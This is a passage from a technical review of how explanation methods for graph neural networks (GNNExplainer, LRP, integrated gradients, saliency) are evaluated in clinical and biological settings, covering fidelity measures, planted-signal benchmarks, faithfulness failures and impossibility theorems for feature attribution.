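*Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, by Jaume and colleagues, was the first of these comparisons to use patients' tissue. It used 4,391 regions from 325 breast tissue slides. Three pathologists had labelled each region by consensus as benign, atypical or malignant. Each region became a graph of cell nuclei, with an average of about 1,470 per graph. The network's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 74% on the test regions. The study is several years old and covers only one network, but it is still unusual in comparing explainers in terms that pathologists use.

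The researchers did not want to rely on fidelity, because GNNExplainer is designed to preserve the prediction and so scores well almost automatically. They asked instead whether the highlighted nuclei look different in different diagnoses. Their separability score works as follows:

1. Take the 5 most important nuclei in each region, then the 10 most important, and so on up to 50.
2. Measure properties of these nuclei, which belong to five concepts: size, shape, variation in shape, density and chromaticity (the texture of the stained nucleus).
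3. For each pair of diagnoses, compute how far apart the two distributions of a property are. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting that would turn one distribution into the other.
4. Average the distances within each concept, and combine the results for the different numbers of nuclei.

Maximum separability uses only the concept that best separates two diagnoses, while average separability uses all five. The three pathologists also ranked the concepts by how relevant they are for telling two diagnoses apart, and the researchers correlated this ranking with the separability scores. The table shows agreement as the sum of these correlations over the three pairs of diagnoses, so it can range from −3 to 3.

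| Explainer | Maximum separability | Average separability | Agreement with pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 12.98 | 6.25 | 0.72 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 9.09 | 5.85 | 1.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.01 | 5.80 | 1.14 |
| LRP | 6.07 | 4.44 | −0.87 |
| Random nuclei | 3.39 | 3.00 | −0.86 |

GNNExplainer separated the diagnoses best, but its large lead in the first column comes almost entirely from the size of the nuclei and is much smaller when all five concepts are counted. Grad-CAM++ agreed best with the pathologists, while LRP agreed with them no better than randomly chosen nuclei did. But each correlation is based on only five concepts, and for benign against atypical tissue even the best methods had a correlation of about zero.

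A high separability score also doesn't show that the network used those nuclei. Malignant regions tend to have larger nuclei, so a rule that always picked the 50 largest would probably score well without using the network.

### Planted signals

Researchers can test explainers on synthetic data, where they know which nodes carry the signal. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) generated small graphs of 8 to 12 nodes with signals of four shapes. A "needle" is a single node that decides the class. A "hub" is a central node with a moderate signal whose neighbours have a stronger one, like a protein that switches on others. A "pathway" is a connected group of five nodes, and a "cascade" is five nodes along which the signal grows. The graph neural networks classified all the test graphs correctly.

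The table gives the average share of attribution, ignoring its sign, that landed on the planted nodes in 20 test graphs.

| Signal | Saliency | Integrated gradients | LRP | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Hub | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Pathway | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Cascade | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

Integrated gradients and LRP recovered the spread-out signals best. For pathways and cascades, saliency and GNNExplainer scored only slightly above 0.42, which is what an explainer would get by scoring all 12 nodes equally. But GNNExplainer almost always gave its top score to a planted node, so it did find part of the signal, which is all its objective requires.

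Higgins and colleagues consider saliency the best method for single drivers because it ranked the needle first in all 20 graphs, compared with 14 for integrated gradients and LRP. But saliency put only 27% of its attribution on the needle in the table, which suggests the opposite. Which method is better depends on whether the user wants the top gene or reads the whole map.

The test may also be unfair to saliency. The planted nodes had much larger values than the background noise, and a graph network applies the same learned weights at every node, so the network could classify these graphs by roughly adding up all the values. It would then be sensitive to every node, and saliency scores spread across all the nodes would be correct, but the test would count them as errors.

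In a separate experiment, Higgins and colleagues compared four LRP rules. For hubs, pathways and cascades, the epsilon and gamma rules put 87% to 98% of the relevance on the planted nodes and always ranked one of them first. The alpha-beta rule put 59% to 84% on them, and the z+ rule 56% to 59%. For needles, all four rules put only 16% to 23% on the planted nodes, but the network in that test was right only 80% of the time. In the main comparison, where the network made no mistakes, the epsilon rule put 65% on the needle.

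Higgins and colleagues' version of the z+ rule ignores negative inputs, and about half of their graphs had a negative signal. Chereda and colleagues also used the z+ rule, but their breast cancer study had no negative inputs, so the result may not carry over to it.

### Known cancer genes

Higgins and colleagues then trained a model to distinguish 1,109 breast tumour samples from 113 normal tissue samples, using gene activity on a protein network. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 90%. They chose four genes with a known role in breast cancer, TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC, and compared the average attribution of each gene and its direct neighbours with the average elsewhere in the protein network.

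With integrated gradients, attribution near the four known cancer genes was 4.4 to 11.2 times as high as elsewhere. With saliency, it was 2.0 to 2.8 times as high. With LRP, the ratio was 1.6 to 2.9 for three of the genes, but the supplementary results give only 0.64 for BRCA1, which the paper's text leaves out. With GNNExplainer, the ratio was below 0.3 for all four, meaning attribution was lower near these genes than elsewhere.

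Integrated gradients' high averages come from a small number of genes. Under this method, a random gene from one of these neighbourhoods outranked a random gene from outside less than 30% of the time. Saliency was the only method above 50%, at 56% to 60%.

GNNExplainer's explanations were not plausible, but they may still be faithful. The network only had to tell tumours from normal tissue, and it may have used genes far from these four.

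Higgins and colleagues also noticed that attribution peaked among the neighbours of the cancer genes instead of at the genes themselves, and compared this to the eye of a storm. They take it as a sign that disease signals are spread over neighbourhoods. A simpler explanation may be that the network received a value of zero for these genes, for instance because their names did not match between the two databases. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients always give such a gene an attribution of zero, but its saliency can still be high. This would fit their results, in which integrated gradients gave all four genes exactly zero, while saliency gave TP53 and ESR1 more than ten times the average for their neighbourhoods.

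### Why GNNExplainer and LRP change places

In the tissue study, GNNExplainer separated the diagnoses best and LRP separated them worst. In the gene study, LRP did well on planted signals, while GNNExplainer did badly both on those signals and near the cancer genes. No experiment has tested why the results differ, but the differences between the studies suggest several reasons.

The most obvious reason for the difference is that the tests measure different things. The tissue study evaluates at most 50 nuclei per region, which favors a method that picks out a small, decisive set. The planted signals test whether an explainer covers the whole signal, which GNNExplainer isn't designed to do.

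The LRP rules also differ. Higgins and colleagues used the epsilon rule in their main comparison, while Jaume and colleagues name the z+ rule in their appendix. The z+ rule was the weakest on most of the planted signals. The formula Jaume and colleagues print differs from the usual z+ rule because it replaces negative weights with their absolute values instead of dropping them. For patient 1 in the toy model, it gives attributions of 4.29 for A, 1.05 for B and 0.67 for C. Region B, which lowers the score, then looks like stronger evidence for disease than C, which raises it. If their code follows this formula, LRP's poor result is little evidence of how LRP performs with other rules.

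The two studies also ran GNNExplainer differently. Jaume and colleagues ran up to 1,000 rounds of optimisation and stopped if the predicted class changed. Higgins and colleagues ran 100 rounds, which may be too few for a graph with thousands of genes.

The studies also used different networks and data. The tissue study used a graph isomorphism network with many image features per nucleus, whereas the gene study used a simpler network with one number per gene. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* cites a finding by Longa and colleagues that graph isomorphism networks are substantially harder to explain than standard graph convolutional networks. Running LRP with the epsilon rule on the tissue graphs would show how much of the reversal is due to the rule alone.

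A recent clinical comparison favours GNNExplainer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directed graph neural networks with partial directed coherence for seizure prediction*, used scalp recordings from 68 people with epilepsy. The nodes are electrodes, and the directed edges estimate how activity at one electrode influences another. The network recognised the period before a seizure with 98% accuracy, or 83% in patients left out of training. They tested each explainer by deleting the edges it ranked highest, and then by keeping only those edges, in steps from 10% to 80%. GNNExplainer did better than integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and a random ranking in both tests. However, the second test, which checks the prediction using only the top edges, is close to what GNNExplainer optimises.

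*Explainable temporal graph-based CNNs for predicting hip replacement risk using EHR data* also compares explainers on clinical data, but the broadest recent benchmark, *Measuring What Matters*, is not clinical. It compares eight explainers on ten tasks, using about two million explanations. It measures whether repeated runs agree, how many changes it takes to flip the prediction when they are made in the explainer's order of importance, whether that order beats a random one, and how long the explanation takes. No explainer was best at everything. Many widely used methods gave nearly the same explanation each time, but their orderings did poorly against random ones, so agreement between runs is not enough to show that an explanation is good.

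### Combining explainers

If no explainer is best, it is tempting to combine several. Higgins and colleagues converted each method's attributions into percentile ranks and averaged them:

consensus = (integrated gradients + saliency + 0.5 × LRP) / 2.5

They then gave every protein a hub score, which is high when attribution is concentrated around it:

hub score = (average at 1 link + average at 2 links) / (2 × average at 3 or more links)

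They also searched for better weights and arrived at 0.69 for integrated gradients, 0.31 for saliency and zero for LRP and GNNExplainer. The table shows where the four cancer genes ranked among about 11,000 proteins.

| Gene | Integrated gradients alone | Consensus | Consensus with tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| BRCA1 | 900 | 149 | 72 |
| ESR1 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| MYC | 27 | 151 | 54 |

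The consensus improved the ranks of TP53 and BRCA1 and worsened those of ESR1 and MYC. Higgins and colleagues designed the hub score after seeing the pattern around these four genes, then tested the tuned weights on the same genes. The ranks therefore don't show whether the method would find a cancer gene that nobody had pointed out.

An explainer might also rank well-connected proteins highly whatever the disease. Higgins and colleagues report that the number of neighbours accounts for 20% of the variation in the hub score from integrated gradients, but only 2% for the consensus. This measure can be misleading when a few scores are enormous, as TP53's consensus score is. A researcher looking for candidate genes would use ranks, and their correlation with the number of neighbours was 0.72 for integrated gradients and 0.79 for the tuned consensus. The consensus therefore did not remove the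 preference for well-connected proteins, although the cancer genes mostly kept their places in the tuned ranking after a correction for the number of neighbours.

The top 100 proteins from each method also pointed to different biology. Integrated gradients highlighted the machinery that makes proteins, saliency highlighted signalling between nerve cells, and LRP highlighted the breakdown of foreign substances. A researcher's conclusions about the same network could therefore have depended on which method they used. The consensus highlighted immune and growth-factor signalling, including ERBB2. This fits breast cancer much better, which makes the consensus more plausible, though not necessarily more faithful to the network.

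Mahindran and colleagues had a more independent check, because they knew from three-dimensional structures where each drug touches its protein. The four explainers overlapped little, but the atoms they agreed on tended to be close to the binding pocket. In the complexes of kinases with their inhibitors, up to 76% of these atoms were within 2 ångströms of it. Many atoms of a bound drug are near the pocket anyway, so this figure needs to be compared with the one for the drug's other atoms, and they report a strong enrichment.

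Agreement between these four methods is still weaker evidence than agreement between four independent methods, because all four, like LRP, give little or no attribution to an input of zero, even if the network relies on it.

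## Does an explanation show what the model used?

A cardiologist who sees leads V1 to V4 highlighted for a front-wall heart attack will probably trust the map. The map is plausible, meaning it fits what experts expect, but it may not be faithful to what the network computed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who stressed that an explanation can have either property without the other, and that faithfulness comes in degrees.

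A match with the textbook proves neither that the model is right nor that the map is faithful. The network may use V1 to V4 but misinterpret them, for example by taking the scar of an old heart attack for a new one. An unfaithful map could also match the textbook. For example, the network might identify the emergency department's ECG machine by a faint hum in every lead, while the explainer gives high scores to whichever leads have the largest signals. In a front-wall heart attack those may well be the chest leads, so the map would look right whatever the network had learned. A faithful map would spread its scores over all twelve leads, which would make no sense to a cardiologist but could alert the developers to the fault.

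In *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained networks whose built-in explanations highlighted almost exactly what people had defined as the correct answer, but whose predictions also relied on attributes the explanations left out. Comparing these explanations with expert opinion would not have revealed the problem. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the input and see how the network responds.

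### Removing the highlighted part or keeping only that part

The two standard measures of fidelity do this in opposite ways:

fidelity+ = average of [p(G) − p(G without S)]

fidelity− = average of [p(G) − p(S)]

G is a patient's graph, S is the highlighted part, and p is the probability the network gives the class it originally predicted. The average is over patients. A high fidelity+ means the prediction needed the highlighted part. A fidelity− near zero means the highlighted part alone was enough for the prediction.

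The toy model gives patient 1 a disease probability of 0.95. The table compares four possible explanations. Removing a region here means setting its value to zero. The last column is the harmonic mean of fidelity+ and 1 − fidelity−, a combined score that *GraphFramEx* (Amara and colleagues, 2022) proposed.

| Highlighted regions | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
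| C | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| A and B | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| A, B and C | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

A correctly scores better than C on these measures. But adding B to A makes the explanation score slightly worse, even though the network compares A with B. This result depends on how we remove regions. If we set them to 1 instead of 0, A alone and A with B both get a fidelity− of 0.

An explanation that includes the whole graph gets the best fidelity score, even though it does not show which parts the model used. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, call this limitation inherent, and their own improved measures also have it. Fidelity scores are therefore comparable only between explanations of similar size.

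The names "Fidelity+" and "Fidelity−" can also mislead because surveys define them differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses "Fidelity+" for a test that starts from an empty input and adds the top-ranked features one by one, and "Fidelity−" for one that removes edges in order of importance. A fast drop in the second test is a good result. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) instead uses the formulas above, in which a low fidelity− is good.

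### Graphs unlike any in the training data

The main objection to both measures is that they rely on the network's predictions for graphs it was never trained to handle. Zheng and colleagues give an example from MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The accepted explanation for many of these molecules is a nitro group, which has only two edges. Fidelity− depends on how a network trained on whole molecules classifies those two edges alone. If the prediction changes, the explanation may have left out something important, or the network may respond erratically to such a small graph.

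The same happens with patients. A tissue graph with 20 nuclei instead of 1,470 doesn't look like any biopsy, and no living person has a hippocampus with a volume of zero.

Zheng and colleagues' fix, robust fidelity, deletes fewer edges. Robust fidelity+ deletes each edge in the explanation with a probability of 10%, instead of deleting them all. Robust fidelity− keeps the explanation and deletes each of the other edges with a probability of 10%. Both average the results over 50 rounds of random deletion. If a graph has 200 edges and the explanation contains 20 of them, ordinary fidelity+ deletes 20 edges and ordinary fidelity− deletes 180, while the robust versions delete about 2 and 18 per round.

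The test of the repair used datasets with a known pattern and made the correct explanation gradually worse by dropping true edges and adding false ones. As the number of errors grows, fidelity+ should fall steadily and fidelity− should rise steadily, which would give rank correlations with the number of errors of −1 and +1. On MUTAG, with a standard graph convolutional network, the correlations were −0.19 for ordinary fidelity+ and −0.28 for ordinary fidelity−. The robust versions reached −1.00 and +1.00.

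In one of the eight combinations of dataset and network, however, all the fidelity measures ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this network generalised poorly. It may instead have learned to solve the task without the known pattern, in which case the measures were right and the explanations should not have been judged against that pattern.

Removing fewer edges also has a drawback. If ten edges each carry enough evidence for a diagnosis, deleting one of them changes nothing, so an explanation that correctly contains all ten gets a poor robust fidelity+ score. Zheng and colleagues mention another approach, GInX-Eval, which fine-tunes the network after removing edges. The reduced graphs then resemble the network's training data, but the test evaluates the fine-tuned network instead of the one that made the prediction.

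### When the answer key is wrong

Planted signals don't fully avoid these difficulties, because researchers know what determines the label but not necessarily what the network learned. Suppose a simulation gives patients a disease whenever the value in region A is raised, and also lowers the value in region C in those patients. A network could reach perfect accuracy using C alone. A faithful explainer would then highlight C and fail the test, while an explainer that always picked the region with the highest value would pick A and pass.

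*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber and colleagues, 2021) is about this problem, and its code includes three test tasks called infection, community and saturation. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, from the Zitnik Lab, introduces the GraphXAI benchmark and raises two related concerns. The first is that a network that predicts poorly may be using an entirely different rationale, so its explanations should not be scored against the planted answer. The second is that in some existing datasets, choosing a random node or edge is enough to recover that answer.

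Results from GraphFramEx suggest that this last concern is serious. On synthetic benchmarks, Amara and colleagues got the best performance from personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how easily a random walk from the target reaches them. This method uses only the links in the graph and no information from the model. On data with a more complex structure, gradient-based methods did better, and no method was best on every measure.

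A test with a planted signal is more convincing if researchers first check that the network depends on the signal, by erasing it from the test graphs and seeing whether accuracy falls to chance. This check doesn't show which part of the signal the network uses. BAGEL, another benchmark, scores faithfulness, sparsity, correctness and plausibility separately, so researchers can see when an explanation matches human reasoning but poorly reflects what the network used.

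### Measures that disagree

Since 2025, several papers have examined the faithfulness measures themselves. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that the common measures all follow one template, in which each measure specifies which changes to the graph are allowed and how to measure the resulting change in the output. The paper also proves that, for some networks and graphs, changing only which changes are allowed can move an explanation's score across the entire scale.

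In their experiment, they scored the explanations of three networks on artificial graphs, first by deleting edges and swapping in material from other graphs, then by deleting edges only. The top two networks changed places, but their scores differed by only two or three points out of 100, which is within the variation between training runs. The proof is stronger evidence that the measures aren't interchangeable.

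They also found that fidelity+ does not penalize an explanation for including links that have no effect on the prediction. For example, a population graph might link patient 1 to patient 2, patient 2 to patient 3, and so on in a chain. If the network has one round of message passing, patient 2 is the only other patient who can affect the prediction for patient 1. One explanation might contain just the link between them, and another might contain every link in the chain. Deleting the links in either explanation cuts patient 1 off from everyone else, so both get the same fidelity+.

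Robust fidelity+ can still reward explanations padded with irrelevant edges. When the researchers enlarged one network's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the score rose from 18 to 21 out of 100. They propose deleting the same number of edges from every explanation. In a padded explanation, more of the deleted edges are irrelevant, so removing them has no effect. With this rule, the same enlargement lowered the score from 54 to 34.

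Azzolin and colleagues also prove that perfect faithfulness can be useless. Some networks are injective, which means that different inputs always lead to different internal results. In these networks, every part of the input that can reach the prediction affects it at least slightly. The only perfectly faithful explanation is therefore the whole graph or, when the prediction concerns one node, everything within L links of that node, where L is the network's number of layers. This explanation is the same whatever the network has learned. A useful explanation has to leave out small influences, so researchers need to decide how much faithfulness to give up for brevity.

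*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, published in November 2026, similarly shows that, for explanations in general, different criteria can rank the same explanations in different orders. The paper describes each criterion by which altered inputs it compares, which response it counts as favourable, and how it combines the results. A study that reports only "high fidelity" does not specify any of these.

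### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation can also satisfy a faithfulness measure while containing nothing relevant. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with graphs that each contain red and blue nodes, plus exactly one green and one violet node. The network must tell whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. It has the two-part design usual for built-in explanations.

The part that selects the explanation can count the red and blue nodes, then choose the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The part that makes the prediction only needs the colour of the chosen node. Every prediction is correct, but the explanation contains no red or blue nodes. It is as if a radiologist pointed to the left corner of every scan with a tumour and to the right corner of every scan without one. Azzolin and colleagues prove that several well-known designs can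 reach the lowest possible error in this way.

To test the faithfulness measures, they then deliberately trained three kinds of network to give irrelevant explanations and recorded the percentage of these explanations that each measure rejected. Higher percentages are better, and the ranges cover the three networks.

| Data | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust fidelity− | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 15–27 | 12–32 | 0–11 | 48–49 |
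| Handwritten digits | 38–58 | 65–93 | 99 | 100 |
| Molecules (MUTAG) | 4–5 | 21–70 | 70–75 | 94–97 |
| Sentences | 9–44 | 8–51 | 4–14 | 49–62 |

EST, the extension sufficiency test, is their own measure. It keeps the explanation, adds back various parts of the rest of the graph, and measures the largest change in the output. If the explanation is enough, none of these additions should matter. The results in the table use 50 attempts per explanation, and more attempts catch more false explanations.

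EST is strict by design, so it may reject a faithful explanation because one of the altered graphs was unlike the training data. It also can't detect irrelevant parts of an explanation, since an explanation that contains everything always passes.

Networks also produced irrelevant explanations without being deliberately trained to, although Azzolin and colleagues had adjusted the settings to favour small explanations. One network classified 87% of handwritten digits correctly while highlighting background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. Another highlighted the digits themselves, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. On sentences, the second network returned the entire graph as its explanation, and EST rejected none.

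All these networks have built-in explanations. A post-hoc explainer runs after the prediction, so it can't pass a hidden code to the network. But researchers judge post-hoc explainers with the same fidelity measures. If a measure can give a good score to an explanation that picks out punctuation as the reason for a sentence's label, a good score from it is weak support for a map of a patient's brain.

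### How much explanations vary

Some explanations change from one run to the next. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) examined this with GNNExplainer in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*. They trained three architectures, with one to four layers each, to distinguish two kinds of artificial graph with 300 nodes. In one kind, links are placed at random. In the other, new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links, which creates hubs.

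Each node had four features: its number of links, the average number of links among its neighbours, its clustering coefficient (how often its neighbours are linked to each other), and its core number (how deep it lies in a densely linked part of the graph). All the neural networks reached 100% accuracy, but the importance GNNExplainer gave each feature changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the internal representation and the random seed. Only the clustering coefficient's importance stayed much the same, and it was low. The researchers saw similar variation with randomly rewired versions of four real networks, including a map of 4,099 human proteins.

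They expected the number of links to matter most, because its distribution is the main difference between the two kinds of graph. GNNExplainer often ranked the neighbours' average or the core number as high or higher, and they count this against it. But their expectation is another assumed correct answer, and it may be wrong. If each new node in the graphs with hubs arrives with three links, almost every node has a core number of 3. In purely random graphs of the same density, most nodes should have a core number of 4. A network could therefore tell the graphs apart by core number alone.

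Each new random seed also produced a newly trained network, so the changes could come from either the network or GNNExplainer, as in the antibiotic resistance study. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge this. Their results are a good reason not to treat the features that matter to one trained network as facts about the task. To measure the explainer's own instability, researchers would need to run GNNExplainer many times on one saved network.

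An uncertainty estimate for a patient's map should separate these sources of variation. Running the explainer repeatedly on a fixed network shows how much its results vary. Retraining the network shows whether equally accurate models rely on different things. Adding random noise to the patient's data, in proportion to the measurement error, shows whether a second scan might have led to a different map. Saliency always gives the same result for the same network and data, so only retraining and noise apply to it.

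In the toy model, for example, the derivative for region B jumps from −2 to +1 when patient 1's value there passes 2. Suppose the measured value is 1.9 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1. If we repeatedly add noise of this size, the value exceeds 2 in about 16% of samples. A doctor learns more from "negative in 84% of samples" than from a single score of −2. Each sampled map is correct for its own input, so a map can be faithful even if it is unstable. A map can also be wrong even if it barely changes when noise is added.

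An explanation can depend on the links in a graph as well as the values. Li, Geisler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, found that a few carefully chosen changes to the links can leave a prediction in place but produce a very different explanation. This affected several common explainers, including GNNExplainer and Grad-CAM. Few hospitals need to worry about tampering, but links can also change for ordinary reasons. If a brain graph links regions whose correlation is above 0.5, two regions may be linked after one scan (0.51) but not after the next (0.49). Li and colleagues searched for the most harmful changes, so their results don't show how often ordinary noise has the same effect.

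### Randomising the network's weights

A basic sanity check is to replace the network's learned weights with random ones and run the explainer again on the same patient. The randomised network has learned nothing about the disease, so if the explanation hardly changes, it can't reflect what the trained network learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* attributes this argument to Adebayo and colleagues (2018) and adds the general principle that a check is useful only if it could show that the explanation is wrong.

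If random weights change the toy model's rule to own value + sum of neighbours' values, gradient × input for patient 1 changes from (6, −2, 2) to (6, 3, 2). B's attribution changes sign, so the full map depends on the weights. But region A ranks first both times, largely because its value is 3, so a paper that reported only the top region would have shown nothing about what the network learned. Researchers should repeat the check with many sets of random weights and compare the complete rankings.

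The whole-graph explanation does very well on fidelity but fails this check, because it stays the same whatever the weights are. Explainers that mainly pick out large input values or well-connected proteins should also fail. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can change with the weights and still misrepresent them.

### What a clinical study should report

These checks need no new patients, and most need only the trained network and the test data. A study that uses explanations as evidence about its model should report:

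1. The model's performance on patients it was not trained on, and explanations for its wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.
2. Fidelity+ and fidelity−, with the size of the explanations and the exact way of removing nodes, edges or features. Replacing a value with one from another patient is usually more realistic than setting it to zero.
3. The same scores for randomly chosen parts of equal size, and for a simple ranking that ignores the network, such as the number of neighbours.
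4. At least one test that alters the graph differently, such as robust fidelity or EST, including any disagreement with the first.
5. How much the top-ranked parts overlap between repeated runs of the explainer, between retrained networks, and between noisy copies of the same patient's data, with a separate figure for each.
6. How similar the maps are after randomising the weights.
7. Experts' ratings of plausibility, kept apart from the results on faithfulness. The experts should also rate maps from a randomised network without knowing which maps are which. If they find both equally convincing, their approval says little about the trained model.

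## Why does each explanation cover only one prediction?

Even if an explanation is perfectly faithful in showing that region A raised one patient's risk score, region A may not raise the score for every patient. In their 2021 survey, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues wrote that researchers "typically" use post-hoc methods to analyse one input and its output at a time, which limits the explanations to the individual level. They list LRP, excitation backpropagation, GNNExplainer and Grad-CAM among these methods.

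"Typically" could describe a habit or a mathematical limit. The survey mentions studies of autism and bipolar disorder that used gradients and activation maps for groups as well as individuals. Researchers can therefore summarise many maps, though each map describes one person.

### The same model, two patients

Patient 2 has the values 1, 3 and 1 in the toy model, so region B stands out instead of region A. The h values are (0, 4, 0) and the score is 4. This is above the threshold of 3, so the model predicts disease for this patient too.

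| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Values of A, B and C | 3, 1, 1 | 1, 3, 1 |
| Score | 6 | 4 |
| Gradient | (2, −2, 2) | (−1, 2, −1) |
| LRP, basic rule | (6, −2, 2) | (−1, 6, −1) |
| Excitation backpropagation | (0.83, 0, 0.17) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Region a small node mask keeps | A | B |

A small rise in region A raises patient 1's score and lowers patient 2's, although the model's weights are the same for both. Region A stands out in patient 1, but in patient 2 region B stands out from its neighbours, which include A.

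The gradient differs because it is a slope measured at each patient's own point. LRP and excitation backpropagation use the same learned weights for everyone, but they multiply those weights by the patient's own activations. A unit whose output is zero passes nothing back, and different units are zero in different patients. Walk scores are also specific to one patient, because GNN-LRP, as Kakkad and colleagues describe it, treats the network as a polynomial near one specific input.

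Ying and colleagues designed GNNExplainer to fit a new mask for each prediction because an edge can be essential to one node's prediction and irrelevant to another's. They objected that a graph's attention weights are the same for every node's prediction. In some tasks, an edge matters only if another path completes a loop, so its importance depends on the rest of the graph.

PGExplainer is the hardest method to classify. Luo and colleagues criticise GNNExplainer's explanations as too customised to give a general understanding of the model, and present their own method as explaining each case "with a global view". PGExplainer does use the same network to produce the masks for all patients, but the user still gets one mask per graph. The network can score the same edge differently for different patients because its inputs differ. For the edge A–B, it would receive the h values 5 and 0 from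 patient 1, and 0 and 4 from patient 2. Only the network itself applies to all patients, and it is no easier to read than the GNN.

### When one explanation would fit everyone

The toy model's explanations vary because of ReLU. Without it, the score would be

y = (2A − B) + (2B − A − C) + (2C − B) = A + C

The gradient would then be (1, 0, 1) for every patient. Gradient × input would still differ, with (3, 0, 1) for patient 1 and (1, 0, 1) for patient 2. But anyone could work out these numbers from the three coefficients, so a single explanation would cover the whole model.

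Some graph neural networks are linear. The simple graph convolution network, for example, removes the nonlinear steps between layers and merges the learned weights into one linear transformation. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues mention a study that used it for autism and ADHD. If the model converts its score into a probability, the gradient of that probability will vary in size between patients, but its proportions between brain regions will stay the same.

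Linearity has a cost. The linear toy model ignores region B and can no longer detect that a region stands out from its neighbours.

Even a linear model gives every patient the same gradient only if they all have the same graph. Each region's coefficient is 2 minus its number of neighbours. If a patient's scan shows no link between B and C, the coefficients become (1, 1, 2), and B, whose coefficient was 0, now affects the diagnosis. Explanations are therefore local both because the network is nonlinear and because patients' graphs differ. Only the nonlinearity matters in a study that uses the same protein network for every patient, but both reasons apply in a study of tissue samples, where each sample has its own graph.

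Even a linear model's explanation describes the model rather than the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help the model cancel out noise. For example, people with large heads tend to have a large hippocampus, so a model could compare hippocampus volume with head size to detect shrinkage. Head size would then get a substantial weight, even if it is unrelated to dementia. The paper lists gradients, LRP, integrated gradients and SHAP among the methods that give importance to such variables. A doctor could easily misread a high importance score as a sign of disease.

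### How far from the patient an explanation holds

A local explanation is unreliable for predicting the effect of a large change. Patient 1's gradient for region B is −2, so someone extrapolating from it would expect the score to fall by 8 if B rose from 1 to 5.

| Value of B | Score the gradient predicts | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | −2 | 7 |

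Extrapolating from the gradient gives a score of −2, which is impossible because the score is a sum of non-negative numbers. The true score is 7, higher than at the start, because the slope changes sign when B passes 2.

Nothing in the gradient shows where such a turning point lies, and the distance to the nearest one differs from patient to patient.

An explanation from a surrogate method depends on the range of inputs it covers. According to Kakkad and colleagues, these methods create altered versions of the patient's graph, record the network's predictions for them, and fit a simpler model to the results. GraphSVX fits a weighted linear regression, and PGMExplainer fits a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which. The user has to decide how far the altered versions may differ from the original. A straight line through the five actual scores in the table has a slope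 of +0.4, while a line fitted only between 1 and 2 has a slope of −2. Both fits are correct for their range, but the first implies that B raises the risk and the second that B lowers it.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Integrated gradients and SHAP look beyond the patient's own values, so they might seem to solve this problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that they can instead be no better than random guessing at showing how a model behaves. The result has three conditions:

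- The method is complete, so its attributions add up to the difference from a baseline output.
- The method is linear. Roughly, if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The model belongs to a moderately rich class, which allows its output to bend in different ways in different places. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

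An example with one blood value shows why this happens. The patient's value is 2 and the baseline is 0. In one model, the risk score equals the blood value. In another, the score rises to 3 at a value of 1, then falls by one point for each further unit. Both models score the patient 2 and the baseline 0, so a complete method must give the blood value an attribution of 2 in both. But a slightly higher value would raise the score in the first model and lower it in the second. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a rich class of models includes those that sum one such curve per feature.

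Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms that doctors use for diagnostic tests. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether a higher value would raise the risk. In the worst case over the models in the class,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A rule that correctly answers "rises" for 80% of the models in which the risk rises would then wrongly answer "rises" for at least 80% of those in which the risk falls. Ignoring the attribution and answering "rises" at random 80% of the time would work at least as well.

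The theorem doesn't cover linear models, whose slope is the same everywhere. It also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete and correctly gives the direction in which the prediction moves when an input changes by a small enough amount. In the toy model, integrated gradients with a baseline of 1 give region B an attribution of 0 for patient 1, although the slope is −2. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM and GNNExplainer either, because their scores don't add up in the required way, but this isn't evidence that they do better.

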